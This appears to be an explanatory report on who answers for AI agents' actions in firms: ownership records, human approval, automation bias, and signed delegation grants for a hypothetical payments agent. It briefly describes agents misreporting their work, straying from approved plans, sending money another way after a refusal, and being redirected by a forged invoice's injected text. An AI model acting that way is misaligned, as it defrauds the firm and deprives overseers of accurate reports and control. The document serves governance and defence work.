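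Requiring several anchors to agree creates diffusion under Naumov and Tao's test. This is less troubling than three reviewers approving the same invoice, because each anchor answers for a different risk. A more serious weakness is that an anchor may have formal authority to reject a risk but no power to prevent it. For example, a vendor might install an update that the finance director has refused. Wang and Liu present their framework as a theory that still needs testing in real organisations, and those tests could usefully measure how often a refusal stops a release.

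### What a contract with the vendor can shift

A contract can assign the vendor work the firm would otherwise have to do itself, such as monitoring the model and logging the agent's actions. It can also give the firm some control, such as 30 days' notice of each update and a right to refuse it. An indemnity can make the vendor pay for losses that its product causes. IMDA recommends settling security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if any gaps leave too much risk.

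A contract can't remove what the firm owes to people who never signed it. If the agent pays a forger, the firm will normally still owe the genuine supplier, whichever company wrote the software. Regulators similarly hold deployers to their own duties when they rely on a supplier. An American broker remains responsible for risk checks it buys from a supplier, and regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer for failing to ensure that the bank supervised one of its suppliers.

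An indemnity also protects the firm only up to the amount the vendor has to pay under it. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly a year's fees. If the cap is $24,000 and the loss is $200,000, the firm bears $176,000 even if the vendor was entirely at fault.

Executives disagree about how to divide such losses. IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting, commissioned a survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. On liability for significant harm caused by an AI system, 20% thought the deployer and vendor should share it in proportion, 14% thought the vendor should bear it, and 19% wanted rules that are still missing or inadequate. A firm that shares the last view has even more reason to negotiate the division of liability before it runs the agent.

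Many vendors reveal little about how their agents work or what they do with data. IMDA says that deployers should ask for disclosures, logs and strong access controls. If the vendor won't supply them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own or restrict what the agent can do. A deployer that can't see inside the product therefore still has a duty, but has to perform it earlier, when deciding whether to use the product and for what. Whoever approved an agent that nobody could inspect to make payments has to explain that decision, even though the finance manager may have a good excuse for not predicting one strange payment.

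MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts agents built into outside software to that software by default. An agent in a calendar program could rearrange meetings but not act in the company's other systems. This limits the harm from a product MSD can't fully inspect, and MSD keeps the power to impose the limit. Most companies seem to do less. In IBM's survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps in how they govern vendors' and partners' AI, only 21% monitored third-party AI risk continuously, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

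### How many organisations have named owners

Most of the available figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell security products or advice. These companies benefit if the problem looks large, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked most directly about individual agents. In its survey of 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025, only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had defined ownership (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

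Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a survey that asked 228 respondents who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of these, 28% named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) says Aembit commissioned the survey. The low figure for business and product owners is worrying because they usually choose the agent's task. A security team can cut off a payments agent but has no special knowledge of which suppliers the firm should pay.

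In a Cloud Security Alliance survey funded by Oasis Security, 51% of 383 respondents listed unclear ownership or accountability among their worst problems with AI and other machine identities (*79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also reports, from a survey of 285 respondents funded by Strata Identity, that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents.

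In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said they had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about which role answers for harm caused by an agent. The most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17%. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 heads of security by IANS, which sells security advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for governing AI. The most common owner was the head of security in companies with revenue under $1 billion, the chief information officer in those with $1 billion to $10 billion, and a chief AI officer or head of AI in larger ones.

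These surveys covered different people and questions, but together they suggest that organisations assign responsibility for AI in general much more often than for a particular agent. A director can be in charge of "AI risk" without knowing that the payments agent exists. In a Token Security-funded survey of 418 professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had, so at least half gave both answers. Some may have been confident because they had just found the missing agents, but others were probably mistaken.

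Concern about unclear ownership extends beyond security staff. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 37% said that AI had confused who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but doesn't say who paid for the survey.

### An ownership record for the payments agent

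One remedy is to give each agent a distinct identity tied to a named owner and a business purpose, as a Cloud Security Alliance research note recommends, according to Stojan (2026) in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* The payments firm needs to record more than that, because several people must act to keep its agent safe, and each of them needs a particular power.

| Job | Holder | Power the holder needs |
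|---|---|---|
| Own the agent | Finance manager | Can see every payment and stop the agent without calling the administrator |
| Stand in for the owner | Deputy finance manager | Has the same powers and practises using them |
| Accept the remaining risk | Finance director | Can block the launch, a higher limit or a vendor update |
| Maintain the gateway | Platform administrator | Can enter a new limit only after the owner confirms it |
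| Check new bank details | A named accounts clerk | Can hold a payment and call the supplier on an independently recorded number |
| Protect the agent's login | Head of IT security | Can revoke the login at any time |
| Supply the agent | A named contact at the vendor | Can reverse a faulty update, and must give notice of new ones |
| Recover money and bear losses | The firm, through its finance department | Has insurance and cash to pay suppliers |

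Above the table, the firm would write that the agent's purpose is to pay matched invoices from existing suppliers on behalf of one named company. The grant allows payments of up to $10,000 a day and expires after three months. The finance director would have to accept the risk again for a new version of the agent, a higher limit or a new type of payment. Other firms could choose different entries, and a business with four employees would have to give several of the jobs to one person.

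The vendor might announce that the agent's next version will match invoices by supplier name when the order number is missing. The finance manager would test it with old invoices, including some forgeries, and the director would decide whether the results were good enough. If the director rejected the new version and the contract didn't let the firm keep the old one, the manager would have to stop the agent.

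The record is most likely to fail when the finance manager leaves. If the agent uses the manager's own login, payments stop when IT closes the account, and someone may move the agent to a shared account to get suppliers paid. If the agent has its own login, it carries on paying invoices with nobody in charge of it. The firm could avoid both problems with a fixed procedure:

1. When the manager resigns, the personnel department tells the finance director, who chooses a successor before the manager's last day.
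2. The successor reads the recent payment logs, tries the stop control and explicitly accepts the role. The successor then issues a new grant or refuses to.
3. If nobody has accepted by the last day, the deputy takes over for ten working days, with a limit of $2,000 a day.
4. If there is still no owner after that, the gateway reduces the limit to zero and staff pay invoices by hand.

The old manager may still have to answer for payments made before leaving, so the firm should keep each version of the record with its dates. The successor answers for the limits and checks from the handover on, but blaming the successor at once for a weakness that didn't appear in the logs would be unfair.

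According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, must issue a new authorisation before each monthly run of the company's payroll agent, including a ceiling on the total transfer. If the post is empty, the next run can't start until someone else entitled to authorise it does so. This prevents the agent from running for years under the authority of someone who has left, but the company needs a deputy to ensure salaries are paid on time.

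Agents that nobody uses need an owner too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that about 76% of the enabled agents that Arrakis Security examined had not run for 60 days but still had working access. The data come from Arrakis's customers. Some of the agents may run only once a quarter, but that is less likely to explain the 44% that had not run for 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request to a web address that didn't verify the sender.

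Abandoned trials add to the problem. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, a security company. Organisations had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent trials, and many had not cleaned up afterwards, although the agents had credentials and access to live systems. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. If the payments firm gives up its agent, the finance manager should have the head of IT security revoke the agent's logins and keys before anyone deletes its entry from the register, because nobody may remember those logins and keys once the entry is gone.

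## Human approval before an action

An owner can set most of an agent's limits in advance but may want a person to decide some actions case by case. The agent stops before each of these actions and asks someone to approve or refuse it. Approval can move responsibility for the action to the person who gives it, but if they had no chance to judge the action, it only records their name.

### What an approver needs

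A person who approves an agent's action takes on responsibility only for what they could judge. Similarly, a surgeon who doesn't warn a patient that an operation may cause deafness is still responsible for the deafness, even if the patient signed a consent form, because the patient never accepted that risk. Approvers must therefore be able to see what the action will do, understand it, have time to consider it and be free to refuse without penalty.

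Many approval requests don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

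Approvers may also not understand the request. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for instance, it states where the copy will go and that the original will not change. The explanation helps only if it is accurate, so a payment request should also show facts taken directly from the firm's records, such as the date the supplier's bank account last changed.

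Assumptions and doubts can drop out of an assessment before it reaches the person who approves the action, even when everyone does competent work. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this qualification attrition. He imagines an AI system summarising an analyst's careful assessment, a manager turning the summary into a briefing and an executive approving it. He argues that the executive needs to be able to find, understand and challenge the grounds for the decision. A longer report doesn't necessarily help, because it can bury a decisive assumption that a short summary could preserve. Hill's account is a theory without data, but the problem is easy to imagine in a payments firm, where an agent might note that a supplier "probably matches, but the bank account is new" and the approval screen might shorten this to "matched".

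A reviewer's freedom to refuse depends more on the workplace than on the software, so it is easy to overlook. If a firm judges reviewers by how many payments they clear, or a manager complains whenever a supplier has to wait, reviewers suffer for each refusal but usually not for a careless approval. The firm has to accept some wrongly delayed payments as normal, and anyone who overrules a refusal should be responsible for the payment.

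When all of these conditions hold, it is fair to ask the reviewer to justify the decision. The vendor is still responsible for how the agent chose the payment, and the manager for how many requests the reviewer had to handle. If the screen hid the new bank account, whoever designed or accepted the screen is responsible for the oversight, and blaming the reviewer would turn the approval into a moral crumple zone.

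### Automation bias

People tend to rely on an automated system's advice and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to respond to events on their instruments, and some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Students with the aid also tended to follow its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

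In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Being accountable for something else, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit.

This supports naming the approver in advance, provided the firm asks them to explain their decisions rather than their speed. But the students could find the mistake just by paying more attention, because their instruments were accurate. Accountability can't help an approver find a mistake if their screen leaves out the relevant fact.

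### How people respond to coding agents

Most of the recent data comes from coding agents, which may ask permission dozens of times a day to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

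Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was about to make an automated check the default, with a second model reviewing each action. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

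The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check was safe. The decline within sessions is still hard to dismiss, because the testers' incentives did not change between the start and the end.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 64% of whom reported often approving at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% reported the same. These developers may assume that checking the code is enough, but a command that deletes data or reads a password does not appear in the finished code.

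Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings or training to solve the problem.

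Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people seem to direct their attention sensibly when a request makes the risk obvious.

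### What a reviewer can know in 20 seconds

Suppose an accounting bureau runs payments agents for many small firms, and one reviewer, Omar, must approve every payment. He gets 400 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each. This takes him about 2 hours and 13 minutes, which seems like a reasonable part of a working day.

The trouble is how little he can find out in 20 seconds. The times in this table are invented but plausible.

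| What Omar needs to know | Where he can find it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the amount match the purchase order? | On the approval screen | 5 seconds |
| Has the supplier's bank account changed? | On the screen, if the designer included it | 5 seconds |
| Has the firm already paid this invoice under another number? | In the payment history | 2 minutes |
| Does the new account really belong to the supplier? | By calling a number from an independent record | 10 minutes |
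| Did the goods arrive? | From someone at the client firm | An hour or more |

Omar can check that the agent's figures agree with one another, which software could do more reliably. He can't tell a good forgery from a genuine invoice. If he spent ten minutes on every request, reviewing them would take almost 67 hours a day.

Now suppose that 12 of the 400 payments go to accounts that have recently changed. Calling those 12 suppliers takes two hours. In the remaining 13 minutes of his original schedule, Omar can glance at 40 of the other payments, chosen at random. He spends the same time as before but can detect a common kind of fraud. The bureau can fairly ask him to answer for the 12 decisions. The other 348 payments go out each day without anyone at the bureau looking at them, and whoever chose the rule for selecting the 12 has to answer for that.

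### Signs of empty approval

IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically, and short response times may mean that they are tired or trust the system too much.

A low override rate may also mean that the agent is good. Suppose two firms each process 1,000 requests, and the reviewers at each correctly refuse ten. Both firms have an override rate of 1%, but the first had only those ten bad requests, while the second had 100 and its reviewers missed 90. Setting a minimum rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by refusing good requests, just as they could raise the entropy measure of their share by disagreeing at random.

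Response times are ambiguous too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a scripted day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action took an average of 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per decision, yet they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests were in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is probably closer to Omar's job.

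Comparing a reviewer's times on easy and difficult requests may be more revealing. Eight seconds is plenty for a $40 stationery bill from a regular supplier, but a reviewer who spends no longer on a $20,000 payment to a new account is probably not checking it.

The most direct test is Anthropic's, in which the firm inserts requests it knows are bad and counts how many the reviewer refuses. The software must block any test payment the reviewer approves. A firm needs quite a few of these tests, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted forgeries could still be missing nearly 14% of such forgeries, at the usual 95% confidence level.

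IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This could identify someone who approves everything, but if most of the team does that, the outlier will be the one careful reviewer. If a manager then asks only that person to explain their decisions, the firm is penalizing them for refusing.

### Which actions, and a plan or a step

IMDA recommends requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments and permanent deletions) or unusual (such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work). Users can add their own limits. Tencent's agent can read files without asking, but it needs a developer's permission to edit them, and that permission lasts only for the current session. Permission to run a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) can last for the whole project, but the agent must ask again if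 a later command of the same type looks suspicious.

A lasting permission saves effort, but it lets one decision authorize many later actions. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule allowing them in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Yan's proposal partly meets this objection by asking the user to confirm the rule, though a tired user may click through that question too. A firm could require someone other than the reviewer to confirm any lasting permission to make payments.

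The agent can instead ask for approval of a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. These rejections show that people engage with plans, but not that they are better at spotting danger in them, since some rejections will be about taste or technical approach. A plan also reveals patterns that aren't visible in single steps, such as nine payments to one supplier, each just below the approval limit.

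But agents don't always keep to the plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling tasks in ways users did not expect. Of the 6,623 failures it identified, 11.5% involved an agent departing from the expected course, including plans the user had approved. In another 10.3%, the agent misreported what it had done, so users can't rely on an agent to tell them when it departs from the plan. These are shares of the complaints on one website and don't show how often agents fail. Approval of a plan is much more useful if separate software compares each step with the plan and stops the agent when they differ.

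A refusal also needs a clear scope. If Omar refuses a payment because the invoice looks forged, the agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle and send the money another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject either one action or the whole approach. Omar's screen could have one button for "not this payment" and another for "nothing more to this supplier until I say so".

### Two approvers

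Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues require additional human review for high-risk changes. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous requests. If two reviewers each caught that share independently, together they would catch about 25%, so they would still miss most of them.

In practice, a second person may add little protection. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation did not report and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed unreported events.

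Anthropic's figures suggest that even a person and an automated check can share blind spots. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands but only six of the 116 that the automated check missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers' refusals to those of the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second approver is most useful when they have different information from the first and answer a different question. One person could confirm that the firm ordered the goods, and another could call the supplier to confirm the bank account. If a forgery got through, the firm would know whose check had failed. The second person should decide without seeing the first one's approval, because seeing it could make them less likely to check for themselves.

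### When nobody answers

IMDA advises denying an action by default if the supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it. Anthropic's coding agent follows a similar rule. After the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent must ask a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, Anthropic's software ends the run.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests the opposite default, in which the action goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it. This might be sensible for moving a meeting. But a user who was asleep during the countdown has not approved the action, and any responsibility they have comes from agreeing earlier to the use of a countdown.

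Treating an unanswered request as a refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent discovers at 2 a.m. that a fault is sending every payment twice, and asks permission to stop the payment run. If no one answers, the losses will grow. The firm should give the agent permission in advance to stop payments but require approval to restart them, and should send requests that can't wait until morning to the owner's deputy.

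### Fewer approvals or approval of everything

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that people should set an agent's limits and review only the exceptions. In its example, an autonomous agent may quote for insurance on properties worth up to £10 million. If it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the software blocks the quote and alerts a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million application. To avoid flooding the underwriter with requests, the design also suspends any agent that reaches a set number of exceptions, for example three in an hour.

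The main risk is that a harmful action may not look exceptional. A £2 million application based on a forged survey would never reach the underwriter. Approving every action at least gives someone a chance to notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. Users also seem to mind unwanted actions more than unwanted questions. Mittal and colleagues found 276 complaints that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking and 81 that it had asked unnecessarily, although people may not bother to post about an extra click. When 73 experienced users rated kinds of failure, the ones they considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

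Yan's experiment provides the best evidence against simply cutting the number of requests. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

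Fewer requests did not make these participants more careful. But the simulated day had at most 18 requests and took about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, so the study could hardly measure the exhaustion Anthropic found after 50. The participants also had no real money or data at stake, and those who set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk.

There is therefore a strong case for asking someone in Omar's position to approve fewer payments, but only if the bureau uses the time saved to give him better information and enforces firm limits on the payments he no longer sees. If it sends him 12 requests instead of 400 but still expects each answer in 20 seconds, he will be no better at recognising a forgery. Having a person approve every action makes more sense during a new agent's first week, when there are few requests and nobody yet knows which are unusual.

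Replacing the human approver with an automated one makes it less clear who is responsible for mistaken approvals. Anthropic's automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans since 14 August 2026. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In these cases it usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. A developer who never changed the default has not meaningfully approved such an action. The developer is responsible for the task and the agent's access, and Anthropic is responsible for how well its check works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

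## Tying a permission to the person who gave it

When a manager lets an agent make payments, the payment software usually has no direct evidence of that decision. The agent presents a login or key, and the software pays if that credential is valid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes a grant of permission, like the manager's, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive action or widens an existing grant. The software can rely on either only if it can identify who gave it and what it covered.

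### What a shared key can't show

An API key is a long password that one program uses to log in to another. Suppose the payments agent, a payroll program and two accountants all use the same key for the gateway. The log records that a payment of $6,000 was made with this key at 3:14 p.m., but any of the four could have sent it. The log also can't show who allowed the agent to pay, and the administrator can't cut off the agent without stopping payroll. Lending the agent the finance manager's password would be worse, because the log would show the manager making a payment the manager never saw.

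*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

If each agent has a separate key, the log identifies the agent but not the person behind it. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that this isn't enough for accountability. Nobody can usefully punish an agent, so the record has to lead back to the person or institution that authorised it.

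### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission it holds legitimately. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a case from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging notes to. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

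The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user gave the name of the billing file as the place to write the debugging notes. Because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, the operating system let it proceed, and it overwrote the billing file. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write output to any file in SYSX, but some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without permission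 to write to the billing file couldn't choose it as the output file.

The payments agent can be confused in the same way. Suppose a sales assistant, who has no authority to spend the firm's money, forwards a caterer's $3,000 invoice to the agent and asks it to pay. The agent has the finance manager's permission to pay suppliers, and the caterer is one. If it pays, the assistant has used the manager's authority to spend the firm's money. Under Hardy's solution, the request would need to carry the assistant's own permission to spend, which the assistant doesn't have.

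Bucci and colleagues describe a newer version in which the wording of an input redirects an agent without breaking any access rule. A forged invoice with the line "our bank details have changed" may do this. Keeping the agent's authorities apart won't help, because the manager did authorise payments to that supplier. The permission has to specify the bank account as well.

### Two identities and a signed grant

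South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for an outside service to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. They call this authenticated delegation. It uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that a program presents to a service:

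- The user's ID token identifies the person. It is the kind that people already use when they sign in to one website through an account at another.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token is the grant. It refers to the other two tokens, sets out what the agent may do, and carries the person's digital signature.

A person's device makes a digital signature using a secret key that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

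The person signs in with an identity provider, such as the company's own sign-in service, then registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The service that receives the agent's request can check with the provider whether the identities are genuine.

A service may need information about the agent as well as the person. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can, but the agent reads only text and can't use a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed its text-only limitation, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

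An agent's identity is harder to establish than a person's because the vendor can replace the model without changing the agent's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying the identity to a fingerprint of the model and to its measured behaviour. At the payments firm, a change of model could then invalidate the grant, and the manager would have to issue a new one. This would be a nuisance if the vendor updated the agent every week.

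### A grant for the payments agent

The firm's grant might contain the following fields. South and colleagues don't prescribe this exact list.

| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Given by | The finance manager, with a reference to the manager's ID token | Whose decision it was |
| On behalf of | The firm's main company, not its subsidiary | Whose money the agent may spend |
| Given to | The payments agent, with a reference to its agent-ID token | Which agent may use the grant |
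| Action | Pay matched invoices from existing suppliers, to the accounts on file | What the agent may do |
| Limit | $10,000 a day | How much it may spend |
| Where | The firm's payment gateway | Which service should accept the grant |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 | When it ends without anyone acting |
| Passing on | To one level of sub-agent, within these limits | Whether other agents may share it |
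| Withdrawal | An address where the gateway can ask whether the grant still stands | How the manager can end it early |
| Signature | The finance manager's | That nobody has altered the entries |

Suppose the agent has paid $7,000 today and now asks to pay $2,400. The gateway would go through these steps:

1. It checks the signature with the manager's public key.
2. It confirms with the identity provider that the manager and the agent are the ones in the grant.
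3. It makes the agent prove that it holds its own secret key, so that a thief who has copied the grant can't use it.
4. It checks the dates and asks whether the manager has withdrawn the grant.
5. It compares the supplier and the bank account with the firm's records.
6. It adds $2,400 to $7,000 and gets $9,400, which is within the limit. (Two requests that arrive at the same moment need more care.)
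7. It looks up whether the firm lets someone in the manager's post give a grant of this kind and size.

If any step fails, the gateway refuses to pay. The signed request must also be inseparable from the authorisation. Bucci and colleagues mention a deployed system that signed the two separately, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid authorisation. The developers fixed this by using one signature for both.

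Most managers will type a grant as something like "let the agent pay our regular suppliers", which software can't enforce as written. South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn such instructions into precise rules, which the manager then reviews and approves. They prefer rules about resources, such as files, accounts and databases, to rules about tasks, because ordinary software can reliably enforce a list of accounts, whereas a model has to interpret what a task includes.

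The weak point is the manager's review of the rules the model writes. The model might turn "regular suppliers" into a list of 340 names that includes a firm the company last paid in 2023. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors, and that an attacker's text could lead the model to write broader rules than the user wanted. The manager would then have signed something they didn't intend. Showing the manager only the 12 suppliers the company hasn't paid in the past year would probably catch more errors than showing the full list.

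A verifiable grant would also help outsiders. Under the agency-law doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal if a reasonable outsider would have believed the agent was authorised, even if the principal never said so. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. A supplier that can check a grant doesn't need to rely on appearances, and the principal has less reason to fear commitments it never authorised. However, checking grants can reduce privacy, since an identity provider that handles every check can track what each agent does and where.

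### How OAuth records who acts for whom

Many companies could build such grants on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. A person who allows a scheduling app to read their calendar is probably using OAuth. An authorization server issues the app a token, which the calendar service accepts instead of a password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program exchange one token for another that suits a different service. The exchange can allow either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the finance manager, so the gateway can't distinguish the agent from the manager. With delegation, the token identifies both, with the manager's name in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent's in the "act" (actor) field.

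The firm has to ask for delegation by having the program that makes the exchange submit a token for the agent as well as one for the manager. Even then, the server might not include both names. If the program submits only the manager's token, the result is impersonation, and the gateway's log will again show the manager making every payment.

Another field, "may_act", identifies who is eligible to act for the manager. The server can use it to reject another agent that presents the manager's token. But the firm's server typically signs the token from this exchange, and the manager's own signature isn't required. The token therefore shows that the server recorded a delegation, and someone who controls the server could record one that never took place. The delegation token that South and colleagues propose is stronger evidence because the person delegating signs it.

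### Mandates for a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed grants for shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls them mandates and uses two for each purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the specific items. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a compatible standard for online commerce, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds.

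Suppose the firm's office manager asks a shopping agent for three monitors. If the office manager is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a document with the items and the total, $870.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved.
3. The office manager sees the items and the price there and approves them, which produces the two signed mandates.
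4. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and the company that holds the card details checks the Payment Mandate.
5. Each side issues a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's document, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changed $870 to $920, the code would no longer match and the purchase would fail. The trusted surface matters just as much, because AP2 treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. If such an agent controlled the screen, it could display one basket and submit another.

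If the office manager will be away, they can sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain conditions, such as three 27-inch monitors for at most $900, and the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a basket, it signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key and sends both the open and closed mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the conditions. AP2 recommends making open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and forbids an agent from using the same open mandate to approve more than one basket.

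An office manager who saw the basket before approving it can't complain later that the monitors were the wrong colour. If the manager signed only conditions, they have accepted any purchase that meets them, including three monitors with terrible reviews. It seems fair to hold the manager responsible for those conditions, but the agent chose the monitors, and whoever supplied the agent may have to explain that choice.

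In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify who should bear the loss. It also leaves out the case where one shopping agent passes a mandate to another.

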